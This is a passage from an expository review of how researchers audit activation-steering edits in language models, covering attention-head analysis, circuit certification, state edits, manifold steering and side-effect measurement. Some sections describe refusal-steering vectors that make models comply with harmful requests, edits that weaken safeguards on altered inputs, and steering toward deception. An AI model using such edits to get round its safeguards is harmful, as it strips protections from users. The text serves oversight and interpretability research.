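### What each head makes of the vector

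We can calculate what a head copies from a steering vector without running the model on any prompt. Let aᵢⱼ be the weight that position i gives to position j, and let W be the head's value and output weights multiplied together. The head normally writes Σⱼ aᵢⱼhⱼW into the stream. If the editor adds αv at every position, it writes

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ(hⱼ + αv)W = Σⱼ aᵢⱼhⱼW + αvW

The last term has no a in it because the weights sum to one. Every position contains the same added vector, so that vector's contribution to the head's output is the same wherever the head attends.

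Suppose a toy head copies the second number of each activation into the third number of the stream. It attends to (3, 1, 2) with weight 0.75 and to (1, 2, 0) with weight 0.25, so it writes 1.25. If an edit adds 2v to both activations, where v = (1, 1, 0), the head writes 3.25 with the same weights. If it instead splits its attention equally, it writes 1.5 before the edit and 3.5 after, so the increase is still 2.

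Cheng and colleagues call vW the steering value vector. Normalisation changes its size from prompt to prompt but not its direction, so the logit lens gives the same list of words for every prompt. The size depends only on normalisation because they edit every position, including those in the prompt. If they edited only the newly generated tokens, the size would also depend on how much attention those tokens receive.

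The product can favour different words from the vector itself. The toy vector v scores highest for "lovely", but this head turns it into (0, 0, 1), which scores highest for "cloudy". In the real models, the method was most useful for vectors that looked meaningless on their own. For one trained Gemma vector, the logit lens listed "disambiguazione", "httphttps" and "Lähteet", but one head's product for the same vector gave "prohibition", "forbidding" and "safety". The Llama vector made from mean activations was also hard to read directly, but the product from one Llama head gave "forbidden", "prohibited" and "cannot". The Qwen vector was already readable, with "illegal" and "unethical" near the top, so the method added less.

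Cheng and colleagues picked these examples by hand from lists of 20 words, which they publish in full. The full list supports the "prohibition" example, since at least 15 of that head's 20 words concern forbidding, prevention or safety. For another head, their figure shows "never", "ephemeral" and "malignant", but most of the full list is fragments and unrelated words such as "ciudad" and "jButton". The summed product of all the heads is mostly noise for that Gemma vector too.

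Some heads also counteract the edit. One Gemma head gave incoherent words, but when Cheng and colleagues reversed the sign of its product, it gave words about harm. The head seems to remove the concept that other heads add.

An auditor who uses this method should also run it on random vectors. A head that specialises in prohibition might produce words about prohibition from many different inputs, in which case the words would describe the head and not the edit. The "prohibition" head gave similar words for all three kinds of vector, so those words could describe either the head or the edit.

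### Edits that take other routes

Edits that change behaviours other than refusal may work differently. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train vectors that make models better at mathematics. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vector at the last layer mainly made the answer more likely to begin with "To". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt, without the vector, gave about three quarters of the vector's improvement.

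The vector one layer earlier kept over half of its benefit when it skipped the attention step and entered just before the feed-forward block. Also feeding it to the values of a single attention head recovered the rest. In Llama, about 70% of the benefit bypassed attention, but no single head accounted for the remainder. These results support the refusal study's finding that an edit can work without redirecting attention, and they are stronger evidence for the role of the feed-forward block. But they cover only the last two layers, where few attention steps remain for an edit to redirect.

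Sinii and colleagues also followed edits made at earlier layers. The change such an edit caused at a later layer was nearly at right angles to the vector trained for that layer, even though both improved the model's answers. So an auditor can't trace an edit by searching for a known vector in later layers.

Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, describe an edit that works almost entirely by changing how much attention heads attend to each token. They studied looped transformers, which pass their activations through the same layers several times, and inserted a small trained layer that changes each token's vector between passes. On a task about who holds a letter after eight handovers, the unedited Ouro-2.6B model answered none of 256 questions correctly, and the edited model answered 251. Copying only the edited run's attention weights, at 16 selected heads,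 into the unedited run gave 248 correct answers, while copying only the values gave none. The edit changes each token by a different amount, so the cancellation that limits a fixed steering vector doesn't apply.

Some editors change only a head's queries, so their edits can act only by redirecting attention. In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) removed the parts of such steering vectors that most affected where heads attended, and most of the steering effect disappeared. An auditor therefore has to trace each kind of edit separately, and shouldn't assume that attention weights are unimportant because one refusal vector hardly depended on them.

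### Removing most of a vector

Attribution patching can also score the individual numbers in a steering vector. Cheng and colleagues calculated the output's average response to each number and set the numbers with a low response to zero. They could zero about 85% of the numbers in the vectors for Gemma, 88% for Qwen and 96% for Llama and keep most of the effect on refusals. The remaining numbers overlapped between the three kinds of vector more than chance would predict.

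A shorter vector may be easier to audit, but the numbers left in it aren't the only ones that could produce the effect. Even removing numbers at random did little harm until about 40% were gone, which means the information is spread redundantly across the vector. The shorter vectors also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Gemma's perplexity on web text, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next word, was 12.8 without an edit, 17.6 with the full vector and 20.1 with 84% of the vector removed.

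Adding and subtracting a shortened vector can also have very different results, so testing only one can be misleading. With only 9 of its 3,072 numbers left, the Llama vector kept most of its effect when subtracted. When added, the shortened vector made the model refuse only 4.5% of harmless requests, compared with 97% for the full vector.

### How many tests a claim about a circuit needs

Researchers usually report a circuit's faithfulness as a single number from a limited set of prompts. Asiaee (2026) points out in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that researchers may also check results during testing or change the tests partway through, which makes an ordinary error estimate unreliable. Asiaee's method gives a range for the faithfulness score that remains valid whenever the researcher stops testing.

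Choosing the best circuit and scoring it on the same prompts also inflates its score, because the circuit won partly by chance. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this leads to false claims. Each test uses two prompts that call for different answers, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and the same sentence with Mary as the giver. The model runs on the first prompt, but the outputs of a few attention heads at the last word are replaced with those heads' outputs on the second prompt. The test succeeds if the model then prefers the second prompt's answer.

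He and colleagues tested claims that some set of at most k heads succeeds more often than a given threshold. They set the threshold half a percentage point above the true success rate of the best such set, so every claim was false. When they scored every candidate set on 100 prompts and accepted the claim if any set passed, they accepted a false claim 38% of the time. With 2,000 prompts, they still did so 16% of the time.

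They also calculated the smallest number of tests that could settle a claim. If δ is the acceptable chance of accepting a false claim, any method that is sure to confirm a true one needs, on average, at least

n = ln(1/δ) / D

D measures how much evidence one test gives against the closest alternative in which the claim is false. If a circuit really succeeds with probability p and the claim is that it succeeds more often than t, then

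D = p ln(p/t) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − t))

For example, if p is 0.86 and δ is 0.05, the claim "more than 80%" needs at least about 240 tests, while "more than 85%" needs about 7,500. The number of tests grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between p and the threshold, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the tests needed.

The 0.85 faithfulness of the refusal circuits is hard to confirm because Cheng and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that reached at least that threshold, so their circuits sit very close to it by design. They also drew the prompts for finding and scoring the circuits from the same two test sets, although circuits found on one kind of prompt largely worked on the other. A claim of at least 0.80 would take far fewer new prompts to confirm and would be almost as useful to an auditor.

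The wording of a claim also affects how much testing it needs. Showing that three particular heads are enough takes one successful example, but showing that no smaller set is enough takes evidence against every smaller set. Ruling out every pair of heads in one model took He and colleagues between 110,000 and 330,000 tests.

To avoid choosing claims after seeing the results, they followed a fixed order:

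1. Search for promising sets of heads on one sample of prompts.
2. Estimate their success rates on a second sample.
3. Write down the claims, the candidate sets and the expected number of tests, and save the file with a code that would reveal any later change.
4. Run the tests on newly drawn prompts until the evidence is strong enough or the budget runs out.
5. Check the winning set on another sample.

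They audited 223 claims in this way on seven models of up to 7.6 billion parameters, and certified 220. Certifying a claim took between 32 and about 45,000 tests, and for 89% of the certified claims the number of tests fell within the range predicted in advance. All three failures involved a threshold of 98%, where the candidates' measured success rates were between 98.04% and 98.10%. After 200,000 tests each, the evidence still wasn't strong enough to certify them.

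He and colleagues also directly certified claims about steering. In five models, they used between 120 and 886 tests to confirm that adding a single direction makes the model refuse more than 90% of harmless requests. These tests don't show which connections carry the direction's effect.

Results from one model may not carry over to another, even when both give the same answers. Three Qwen models recalled capital cities almost perfectly, but the middle-sized one needed two attention heads to do it, while the smallest and largest each needed three. If a developer replaces a model with a larger one from the same family, the auditor has to test the circuit again.

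A certificate also covers only the kind of prompt tested, and it relies on the assumption that swapping activations is a fair way to find a mechanism. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, argues that high faithfulness can't justify such assumptions, and that researchers should list them, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if it failed. For a refusal edit, researchers might report the model, layer, strength and token positions, the 900 connections, a faithfulness of at least 0.80 and the source of the new prompts. They should also report what happens when they patch in activations from a different unedited prompt, since a circuit that passes with only one choice of comparison may score well because of that choice.

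## Whether the model computes from the edited value

A circuit shows which connections carry an edit's effect, but it doesn't show what the later layers do with it. Suppose a model is adding 3 and 4, and an edit changes its answer from 7 to 12. The edit may have turned the 3 into an 8 inside the model, so that later layers added 8 and 4, or it may have only made "12" a more likely next word. We can test this by applying the same edit when the model is asked to multiply the two numbers. The model should answer 32 if the 3 has become an 8, whereas if the edit favours "12", the model should be more likely to answer 12 whatever the task.

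A state edit changes a value that the model then computes with, while an answer push only favours a particular output. Auditors need to know which kind an edit is because they cannot test every prompt. If it is a state edit, they can work out what should happen on an untested prompt from the new value and how the model usually uses it. If it is an answer push, test results are weak evidence about prompts that differ much from the tested ones.

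### Flipping a hidden bit

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, built a task in which the two kinds of edit give different results. A model reads a list of moves and writes down the current state after each one. A state consists of two visible bits and a hidden bit. Each move flips one visible bit, so anyone can work out the visible bits by counting moves. The hidden bit also depends on the order of the moves, so the model has to keep track of it. (It is hidden only in this sense, since the model writes it down with the others.)

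The team took its rules from two mathematical systems with eight elements each, the quaternion group and the dihedral group. With one way of labelling the states, two of the quaternion moves work like this:

- Q flips the first visible bit. It also flips the hidden bit if the first visible bit was 1.
- T flips the second visible bit. It also flips the hidden bit if the two visible bits were different.

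Starting from 00 with hidden bit 0, T then Q leads to 11 with hidden bit 0, while Q then T leads to 11 with hidden bit 1.

Now suppose the model has just written 11 with hidden bit 1. The researchers leave the text as it is and change the activation at the token for the hidden bit:

h′ = h + P(μ(edited state) − μ(original state))

Here μ is the model's mean activation in a given state, and P keeps only the part of the difference in 16 chosen dimensions out of 3,584. The edited state is 11 with hidden bit 0. If the model computes from the edited state, the next state should change as follows.

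| Hidden bit at 11 | Next state after Q | Next state after T |
|---|---|---|
| 1, as the model wrote | 01, hidden bit 0 | 10, hidden bit 1 |
| 0, after the edit | 01, hidden bit 1 | 10, hidden bit 0 |

An edit that only favoured writing 0 would give hidden bit 0 in both columns.

Shih and colleagues ran the test on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had fine-tuned to write out its states. They supplied the correct states up to the edit and checked whether the next hidden bit matched the edited state. It matched 80% of the time under the quaternion rules and 91% under the dihedral rules. With control edits of the same rank, in random directions or in directions outside the 16 dimensions, it matched about 2% of the time.

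The move-swap test kept the edited state fixed and changed the next move. The model wrote the bit that fitted the actual move more often than the bit that fitted the alternative move, by 57 percentage points under the quaternion rules and 68 under the dihedral rules. This rules out the possibility that the edit only pushed the model towards a fixed bit, because the model would then have written the same bit after either move and the gap would have been zero.

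To test whether the edited activation also carried the next answer, the team inserted an activation from another run that had reached the edited state but then gone on to a different hidden bit. Under the quaternion rules, the model followed the current move 80% of the time and the other run's continuation 20% of the time. Under the dihedral rules, the split was 90% to 10%. So the model was mostly applying the current move to the edited bit rather than copying a result from the other run.

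These results depend on the fine-tuning. Shih and colleagues also tested the original model and a version trained on the same moves with only the final answers. A probe could read the hidden bit perfectly at the edited token in all three models, because the bit is written in that token. But the original and answer-only models stayed at chance when the team edited the bit. Training a model to write out its states apparently made later steps use the written bit. We can't assume that an ordinary model's written reasoning works the same way.

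The main result held in a second model, Mistral-7B, where agreement was 93% and 94%. When the Qwen model wrote its own states up to the edit, agreement fell to 66% under the quaternion rules, below the pass mark of 70% the team had set in advance, but stayed at 90% under the dihedral rules. The final answer followed the edited bit 72% and 85% of the time. These figures cover only the runs in which the model had made no mistake before the edit, which were 46% of the quaternion runs and 77% of the dihedral ones.

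*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) gives another example of a value that is easy to read but hard to edit. A classifier-like readout of a model's last few reasoning tokens predicted how settled its choice of action was, with a rank correlation of 0.77. But the paper's edits at those tokens didn't reliably produce the intended action. The paper had no steering direction already known to work on that model, so its edits may have been poorly chosen.

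### Function vectors at their natural size

Most steering vectors act on behaviours that have no known exact rule, so researchers can't run the same tests on these vectors. Shih and colleagues therefore used a less direct test on function vectors, a common kind of steering vector that Todd and coauthors introduced in 2023.

A function vector makes a model perform a task, such as translating words into Spanish. To build one, a researcher writes prompts with ten worked examples and a query, then makes versions with the answers shuffled so that, for example, "dog" goes with "gato" and "cat" with "perro". The researcher copies attention heads' outputs from the correct prompts into the shuffled ones to find which heads improve the model's answers. The function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs at the last token over many correct prompts.

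The team first built a function vector for the quaternion task. It produced the intended next state in 64% of new cases, compared with 80% for the bit edit. But the function vector was more than twice as large as the bit edit, and at most 13.4% of its squared length lay in the bit edit's 16 dimensions. So the two edits had similar success rates but changed mostly different things. Later layers might still have turned the function vector into a change of the hidden bit, and a move-swap test would check this more directly than comparing the vectors.

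Shih and colleagues then turned to ordinary word tasks. If a function vector works by giving the model the activation it would normally have during the task, two other edits should also work. One copies that activation from a correct prompt into the shuffled prompt. The other adds the function vector after shrinking its length to match the distance between the activations for the correct and shuffled prompts. They tried both on 64 new prompts per model, editing the activation only at the last token, and measured how much each edit raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the same gain as copying in the correct prompt's activations at the tested layer and every later layer.

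| Edit to the shuffled prompt | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector at its usual strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector at natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Correct activation, tested layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Natural change, enlarged to the function vector's size | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Function vector for another task, same size | 0.665 | −0.028 |
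| Random direction, same size | 0.175 | −0.316 |

The effective vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. At natural size, they had almost no effect, and the model's own activation also had almost none. The large vectors therefore don't recreate the activation that the model normally has at that layer.

The reference edit's effect is a little inflated because the edit includes the last layer, which determines the next word almost directly. But the effect of copying one layer was also tiny in absolute terms. More importantly, all the heads used to build the vectors are in later layers than the one where the team added the vectors. The model's own activation at the tested layer may not yet contain what those heads contribute, so it is less surprising that copying it had so little effect. The experiment also left the shuffled examples in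 place, and later layers could still use them. Shih and colleagues accept that the model may represent the task in another layer, at another token or across several activations.

The last three rows show whether the vector's direction matters once its size is fixed. Llama responded only to the right function vector. Qwen responded at least as well to a vector for another task as to the right one, but less to a random direction. We can't treat this as a general difference between the models, since the team tested one task and one layer in each and chose that task and layer because steering worked well there.

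Two more experiments tested what the large vectors might be doing. In one, the researchers added a vector at its usual layer and subtracted it later. The effect should have survived if the model had quickly turned the vector into its own task state, but in all 14 cases it disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the model, from about layer 18 at the earliest. In the other, they assigned the correct answer to one of two arbitrary labels and then swapped the labels. The unedited models usually followed the new assignment but the steering effect didn't, so the vector isn't a general signal for "give the correct answer" either.

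### Three claims about one edit

People often say that a steering vector makes a model "believe" or "treat" something as true. This combines three claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | Test | Hidden-bit edit | Llama function vector | Qwen function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edit changes behaviour | Compare answers with and without it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Its direction matters | Try edits in other directions | Yes | Yes | Only partly |
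| Later computation uses the edited value | Change the next operation and check the result | Yes | Not shown | Not shown |

A change in behaviour alone can't confirm that a vector represents what it is named for. If the vector's direction matters, it has some specific relation to the behaviour, but it may still just push the model toward a particular answer. Only testing whether later computation uses the edited value supports predictions about how that value will combine with something new.

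An auditor who doesn't know the model's exact rule could still approximate this test. Suppose an author claims that a vector makes a model treat the user as a child. The auditor can ask the model how much sleep the user needs, whether the user can sign a lease and how to explain inflation to the user. If the vector only makes the model use simpler words, the explanation of inflation will change but the advice about sleep and leases probably won't. The answers need to depend on age in different ways, and the auditor should write down the expected answers before applying the edit.

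### Editing a value wherever the model stores it

A one-layer edit can also fail because the model keeps the same information in several places. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) discusses a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello. Editing the last token at several layers let researchers change the model's internal record of the board more effectively. The paper suggests that controlling the model may require edits at more than one layer, even though one layer may be enough to read the record.

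McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, edit many tokens across all layers. Their method, DISCOVER, starts from the problem that a sum of word vectors can't distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats". It therefore represents each word together with its position or grammatical role. In their terms, the word is a filler, and the whole representation is

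W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Each f is a vector for a filler, and each r is a vector for its role. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in f by every number in r, and W and b turn the sum of the results into an activation. For example, suppose the letters A, B and C have the values 1, 2 and 3, and the roles "first" and "second" are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The pair CA is then (3, 1). To change its second letter to B, we subtract 1 × (0, 1) and add 2 × (0, 1), which gives (3, 2).

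McCoy and colleagues trained this formula to reproduce the activations of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. They then replaced the model's activations for the input with the formula's output. Average accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points on any task. This shows that the formula keeps the information the model needs, although it may also contain information the model doesn't use.

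Next, they used the formula to edit the model's activations. For the sum −2 + 3 × −4, they subtracted the contribution of "3" and added that of "8", at every token that should contain it and at every layer. The model's answer changed from −14 to −34. They tried 31 kinds of edit, 100 times each, and the model gave the expected answer 90.3% of the time on average. Edits that changed a number, like this one, succeeded 97.8% of the time.

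The arithmetic edits are good evidence that the edit doesn't simply push the model toward a particular answer. The change from 3 to 8 is the same whether the other number is −4 or −5, so the edit can't contain the product, and the model has to work it out. Some of the grammar edits give similar evidence. In one kind, the researchers moved a phrase such as "who helped the doctor" from the object of a sentence to its subject while the model was putting the sentence into the present tense. The model then had to change a verb from singular to plural to agree with its new noun, and it gave the whole expected sentence 95.8% of the time.

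However, an edit that changes every later token at every layer is close to giving the model a different prompt. It shows that the model computes from these representations taken together, which is a weaker result than finding one activation that controls the next step. When McCoy and colleagues edited only the target token, the edit worked almost as well for replacing a word or number, but much less well for moving a word to a new role.

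This method is useful to an auditor mainly because the person making the edit can state exactly which number changes, in which position, and to what. The auditor can then compare the edited model with an unedited model run on the changed prompt. The main drawback is that a person has to specify the roles in advance. This is feasible for short sums and sentences built from templates, but nobody has a comparable list of roles for honesty or a tendency to refuse. The experiments on GPT-OSS alone took a little over 3,000 hours of computing on high-end GPUs.

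### Keeping an edit within the natural range

A very large edit can make a model's answers worse, but it can also produce the expected answer in a way the model never uses on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a small worked example. A network sorts activations of four numbers, h₁ to h₄, into class A or class B, and assigns class A if the total output of its units is positive. One unit computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄, or zero if that is negative.

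| | Natural activations | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) |
| Class B | (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0.5) |

The unit outputs zero for all four natural activations. The usual difference-of-means vector is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to (0, 0, 1, 0) produces (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the unit now outputs 0.5. The network switches to class A, as the engineer intended, but the two units that normally identify class A both stay at zero. For the other class B activation, the same vector switches the network to class A through one of those two units.

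Someone who checked only the answers would conclude that the vector had made both inputs look like class A. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third possible answer, C, that depends partly on a signal from the context. The stray 0.5 then lets a signal of 0.8 produce C, although a signal below 1 would never do so naturally. An edit could therefore pass every test in one context and fail in another.

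They also found that three common methods moved real models' activations away from their natural distribution: adding a difference of means, replacing activations with autoencoder reconstructions, and a learned form of activation patching. This doesn't necessarily invalidate the methods, since movement within the null space is harmless for most purposes.

An edit can stay closer to the natural distribution by following its shape. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the activations for each correct answer, and the seven averages formed a loop in the order of the week. If the days lay evenly around a circle with a radius of 1, the midpoint of a straight-line edit from Monday to Thursday would be only 0.22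 from the centre, far from any day. Manifold steering avoids this region by moving the activation around the loop.

Wurgaft and colleagues compared steering along a curve (manifold steering) with steering along a straight line, using weekdays, months, letters and ages. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's most likely answer moved smoothly through Tuesday and Wednesday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between non-adjacent days and sometimes went to unrelated words. Over the whole path, the outputs from manifold steering were on average 2.8 times closer to the model's natural outputs than those from straight-line steering.

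They also worked in the opposite direction, choosing a natural sequence of outputs and searching for activations that produced it. The resulting paths matched the curve fairly well for weekdays, with an R² of 0.77 compared with 0.42 for a straight line, but less well for ages, at 0.47 compared with 0.24.

To draw such a curve, researchers need examples labelled with the concept's values, which are easy to get for weekdays but much harder for a trait like honesty. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) tries to avoid labels by learning the surface directly from activations.

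An edit can stay on the curve without being a state edit. In the weekday experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues edited layer 28 of 32, when the model had probably worked out most of its answer, and they grouped the activations by that answer. The edit may therefore have been a natural-looking answer push. To test for a state edit, they would have to change Monday to Thursday before the model did the calculation. A state edit should then make the model answer Saturday if the prompt asks for the day two days later, and Sunday if it asks for three.

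## What else an edit changes

An edit can change exactly the value its author intended and still affect behaviour the author never considered. For example, if an edit makes a model treat the user as a child, the model may explain inflation more simply, as intended, but also leave out details an adult would need.

A side effect is any change in behaviour that an edit causes besides the intended one. Specificity is the extent to which an edit avoids side effects. An edit is reliable if it moves the target behaviour in the intended direction on nearly every input, whatever its side effects.

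Papers on steering usually report how much an edit changed the average score on the target behaviour. An auditor can't judge the edit's specificity from this average, because the prompts test only the target. Nor can they judge its reliability, because the average combines results from inputs that improved and inputs that got worse. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, reviewed what else twelve earlier papers had tested. Eight had measured fluency or general ability, and two had looked at behaviour closely related to the target (one of them only partly). None had checked whether the related behaviour held up when the inputs changed.

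### Side effects across seven areas

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered one behaviour at a time and measured many others. Five sets of experiments aimed to make models comply with harmful requests, reduce two kinds of hallucination (contradicting a supplied text and inventing unsupported facts), and reduce two kinds of bias (giving stereotyped answers and agreeing with toxic statements). They then tested each edited model on 17 datasets covering these three areas and four others: social behaviour, reasoning, honesty about facts, and moral and political judgement. The social behaviour tests looked for flattery, favouring particular brands, claiming human traits and prolonging conversations unnecessarily.

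They compared five steering methods, two that remove a direction and three that add one, on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They summarised the side effects of each edit in one number, which they call entanglement:

entanglement = √( (1/n) Σ (y′ − y)² )

Here n is the number of datasets that don't test the target, and y and y′ are the scores on one of these datasets before and after the edit.

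Social behaviour and moral and political judgement changed most, whichever target the team steered. In the worst-affected area, average entanglement was above 10% for Llama and around 5% for the other two models. For reasoning, it stayed below 2%. The largest single deterioration was 76%, in a social behaviour. Many papers test only reasoning, which would have missed most of these changes.

Two edits with the same success on the target can also have opposite side effects. In Llama, vectors built by contrastive activation addition and by principal component analysis both raised accuracy on the invented-facts test by 50%. The principal component vectors also made the model contradict supplied texts less often, while the contrastive vectors made it do so more often. The side effects of a single method also varied between models. Edits meant to reduce contradictions moved Gemma's political answers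 to the left and Llama's to the right. Results for one method and model are therefore weak evidence about other methods or models.

The entanglement score loses a lot of information. Because it squares the differences, it treats improvements and losses alike. An edit that changed only one of 16 scores, by 40 points, would get an entanglement of 10, and so would an edit that changed all 16 by 10 points. Random variation in the answers also raises the score, so an auditor should compare it with the score from two runs of the unedited model.

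Siu and colleagues also compare methods by dividing the gain on the target behaviour by the entanglement. Entanglement can't be negative, so a negative ratio means that the edit made the target behaviour worse. One method of reducing hallucination in Gemma, for example, has a ratio of −0.96. Siu and colleagues instead take a negative ratio to mean that an edit added more entanglement than it improved the target.

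All these edits had already passed a filter. The team discarded any edit that changed the model's next-word probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. When they removed the filter, entanglement often more than doubled. (They also tried applying edits only to prompts that resemble the target, an approach that the next section covers.)

*A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) attributes side effects like these to behaviours that share part of the model's activation space. Friendliness and formality overlapped in the same way, on a smaller scale, in the toy model, where adding the direction for one also increased the other.

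### Specificity when the inputs change

Goyal and Daumé divide specificity into three parts. General specificity means the edit preserves fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means it preserves behaviour closely related to the target. Robust specificity means it also preserves that related behaviour on inputs unlike those used to build and tune the edit. They tested five steering methods on four models with two to eight billion parameters.

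One of their edits was meant to make a model trust a supplied text over what it learned in training. For example, if the model learned that Arkansas won the 1994 college basketball championship but the text says Duke did, the edited model should answer "Duke". To test control specificity, they asked the same question with no text, so the right answer was "Arkansas". To test robust specificity, they added a distracting text about Kentucky winning in 1996. The answer should still be "Arkansas", because the text is about a different year.

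The table gives each unedited model's accuracy, followed by the range of changes across the five methods.

| Model | Contradicting text (target) | No text (control) | Distracting text (robust) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.35, up 0.17 to 0.22 | 0.49, −0.06 to +0.03 | 0.46, down 0.21 to 0.25 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.55, up 0.21 to 0.27 | 0.42, −0.03 to +0.05 | 0.25, down 0.17 to 0.24 |
| Llama 3B | 0.52, up 0.08 to 0.15 | 0.32, −0.07 to 0.00 | 0.22, down 0.14 to 0.18 |
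| Gemma 2B | 0.55, up 0.08 to 0.14 | 0.18, −0.04 to +0.02 | 0.14, down 0.10 to 0.13 |

The edits passed the control test fairly well, but every method failed the robust test on every model. Accuracy fell less in the weaker models only because they had less to lose. Gemma's accuracy with a distracting text fell almost to zero, from 0.14 to between 0.01 and 0.04.

The training examples may explain this. Goyal and Daumé included questions with no text so that the edit would leave those answers unchanged, and it mostly did. But they included no distracting texts, and the edit seems to have made the models rely on any text present, whether or not it answers the question.

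General specificity mostly held too, but one exception shows that an edit can do well on its target and still damage other abilities. In the larger Llama model, a vector trained directly on the desired answers had the joint-best result on the target and slightly improved accuracy when the model was given no text. But accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 0.55 to 0.28, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options. In the other application, reducing needless refusals, the edits mostly passed the standard safety test but weakened the models' safeguards on altered inputs.

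The distracting texts were written by hand, and other kinds of irrelevant text might do less damage. Still, real systems often retrieve documents that are on the right topic but don't answer the question, so this failure is likely in practice.

### When a score credits the wrong change

Even a score on a test of the target behaviour can improve for the wrong reason. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a 2025 workshop paper, Raedler, Li and colleagues steered models away from social stereotypes. The edits suppressed stereotyped answers in pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated answers in fine-tuned models. Raedler and colleagues point out that aggregate scores hide this difference, and they call the degree to which an edit affects a model as intended "intervention fidelity". They hypothesise that fine-tuning squeezes activations into fewer directions, so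 that unrelated behaviours overlap more.

StereoSet, a common test of bias, shows how an aggregate can hide such a difference. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) gives an example of its three kinds of option: "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" (the opposite) and "fish" (unrelated). The test's combined score rewards models for avoiding unrelated options and for choosing the other two equally often. In a simplified form, with one choice per prompt, it is

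combined score = (% of choices that aren't unrelated) × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

where S is the percentage of stereotyped choices among those that aren't unrelated. The counts below are invented.

| | Stereotyped | Opposite | Unrelated | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 48 | 32 | 20 | 64 |
| Edit A | 40 | 40 | 20 | 80 |
| Edit B | 60 | 40 | 0 | 80 |

Edit A removes the preference for stereotypes. Edit B leaves the preference at 60% and only removes the unrelated answers, so the model gives more stereotyped answers than before. Both edits raise the combined score from 64 to 80, so an auditor needs the three separate counts to tell the edits apart.

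Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, found a real case in BBQ, another widely used bias test. Some BBQ questions come with too little information to answer, and the correct choice is "unknown". The published score for these questions is the product of two things:

score = (share of questions answered) × (lean towards stereotypes among those answers)

The lean is 0 if the model has no preference and 1 if every answer is stereotyped. An edit can therefore bring the lean closer to 0 just by making the model answer "unknown" more often.

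Li and colleagues applied a standard debiasing edit to a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it on 28,824 questions. The bias score on ambiguous questions fell in all 11 categories, such as age and nationality, but on questions with a definite answer, where the score ignores "unknown" responses, it fell in only eight. For religion, the published score on ambiguous questions fell slightly, from 0.075 to 0.072, while the share of those questions that the model answered dropped from 84.5% to 48.5%. Dividing the score by that share shows that the answers the model still gave were more stereotyped than before, with the bias among them rising from 0.089 to 0.148.

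In six categories, the edit also wrongly changed the model's answer to "unknown" on 20.8% of 1,500 questions that had a definite answer. An edit of the same size in a random direction had almost no effect on the age questions, so disturbing the model's computation doesn't alone explain the result.

This problem doesn't always occur. In a smaller Llama model, the edit barely changed how often the model answered in five of six categories, and it reduced the model's lean on questions with definite answers in all six. Answering less often accounted for more than half of the change in score in 17% of 99 combinations of settings, and for all of it in 11%. An auditor can't identify these combinations from the score alone.

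### Which behaviours and inputs respond

Some behaviours are much easier to steer than others. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, built steering vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B and compared steering with prompting, or telling the model how to behave. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100. For personality traits, steering averaged 90.8 and prompting 87.9. For misaligned behaviours such as deception, the scores were 71.3 and 69.4. But for stock characters such as pirates, steering scored 67.1 and prompting 88.7, and for public figures such as Marie Curie, the scores were 51.4 and 89.1.

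Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can strengthen a tendency the model already has but can't supply the facts needed to imitate a particular person. This fits the broad pattern, but they added every vector at the same layer, and some of the weaker behaviours may have needed a different layer.

Results also vary between inputs for a single behaviour. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, reported that irrelevant biases could strongly affect how well a vector worked on each input, and that some vectors failed after reasonable changes to the prompt. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how often a vector pushes the model away from the wanted answer. They tested Llama-2-7B-chat on 36 datasets of two-choice questions about behaviours and attitudes.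 For each question, they subtracted the unwanted answer's score from the wanted answer's score, with and without the edit.

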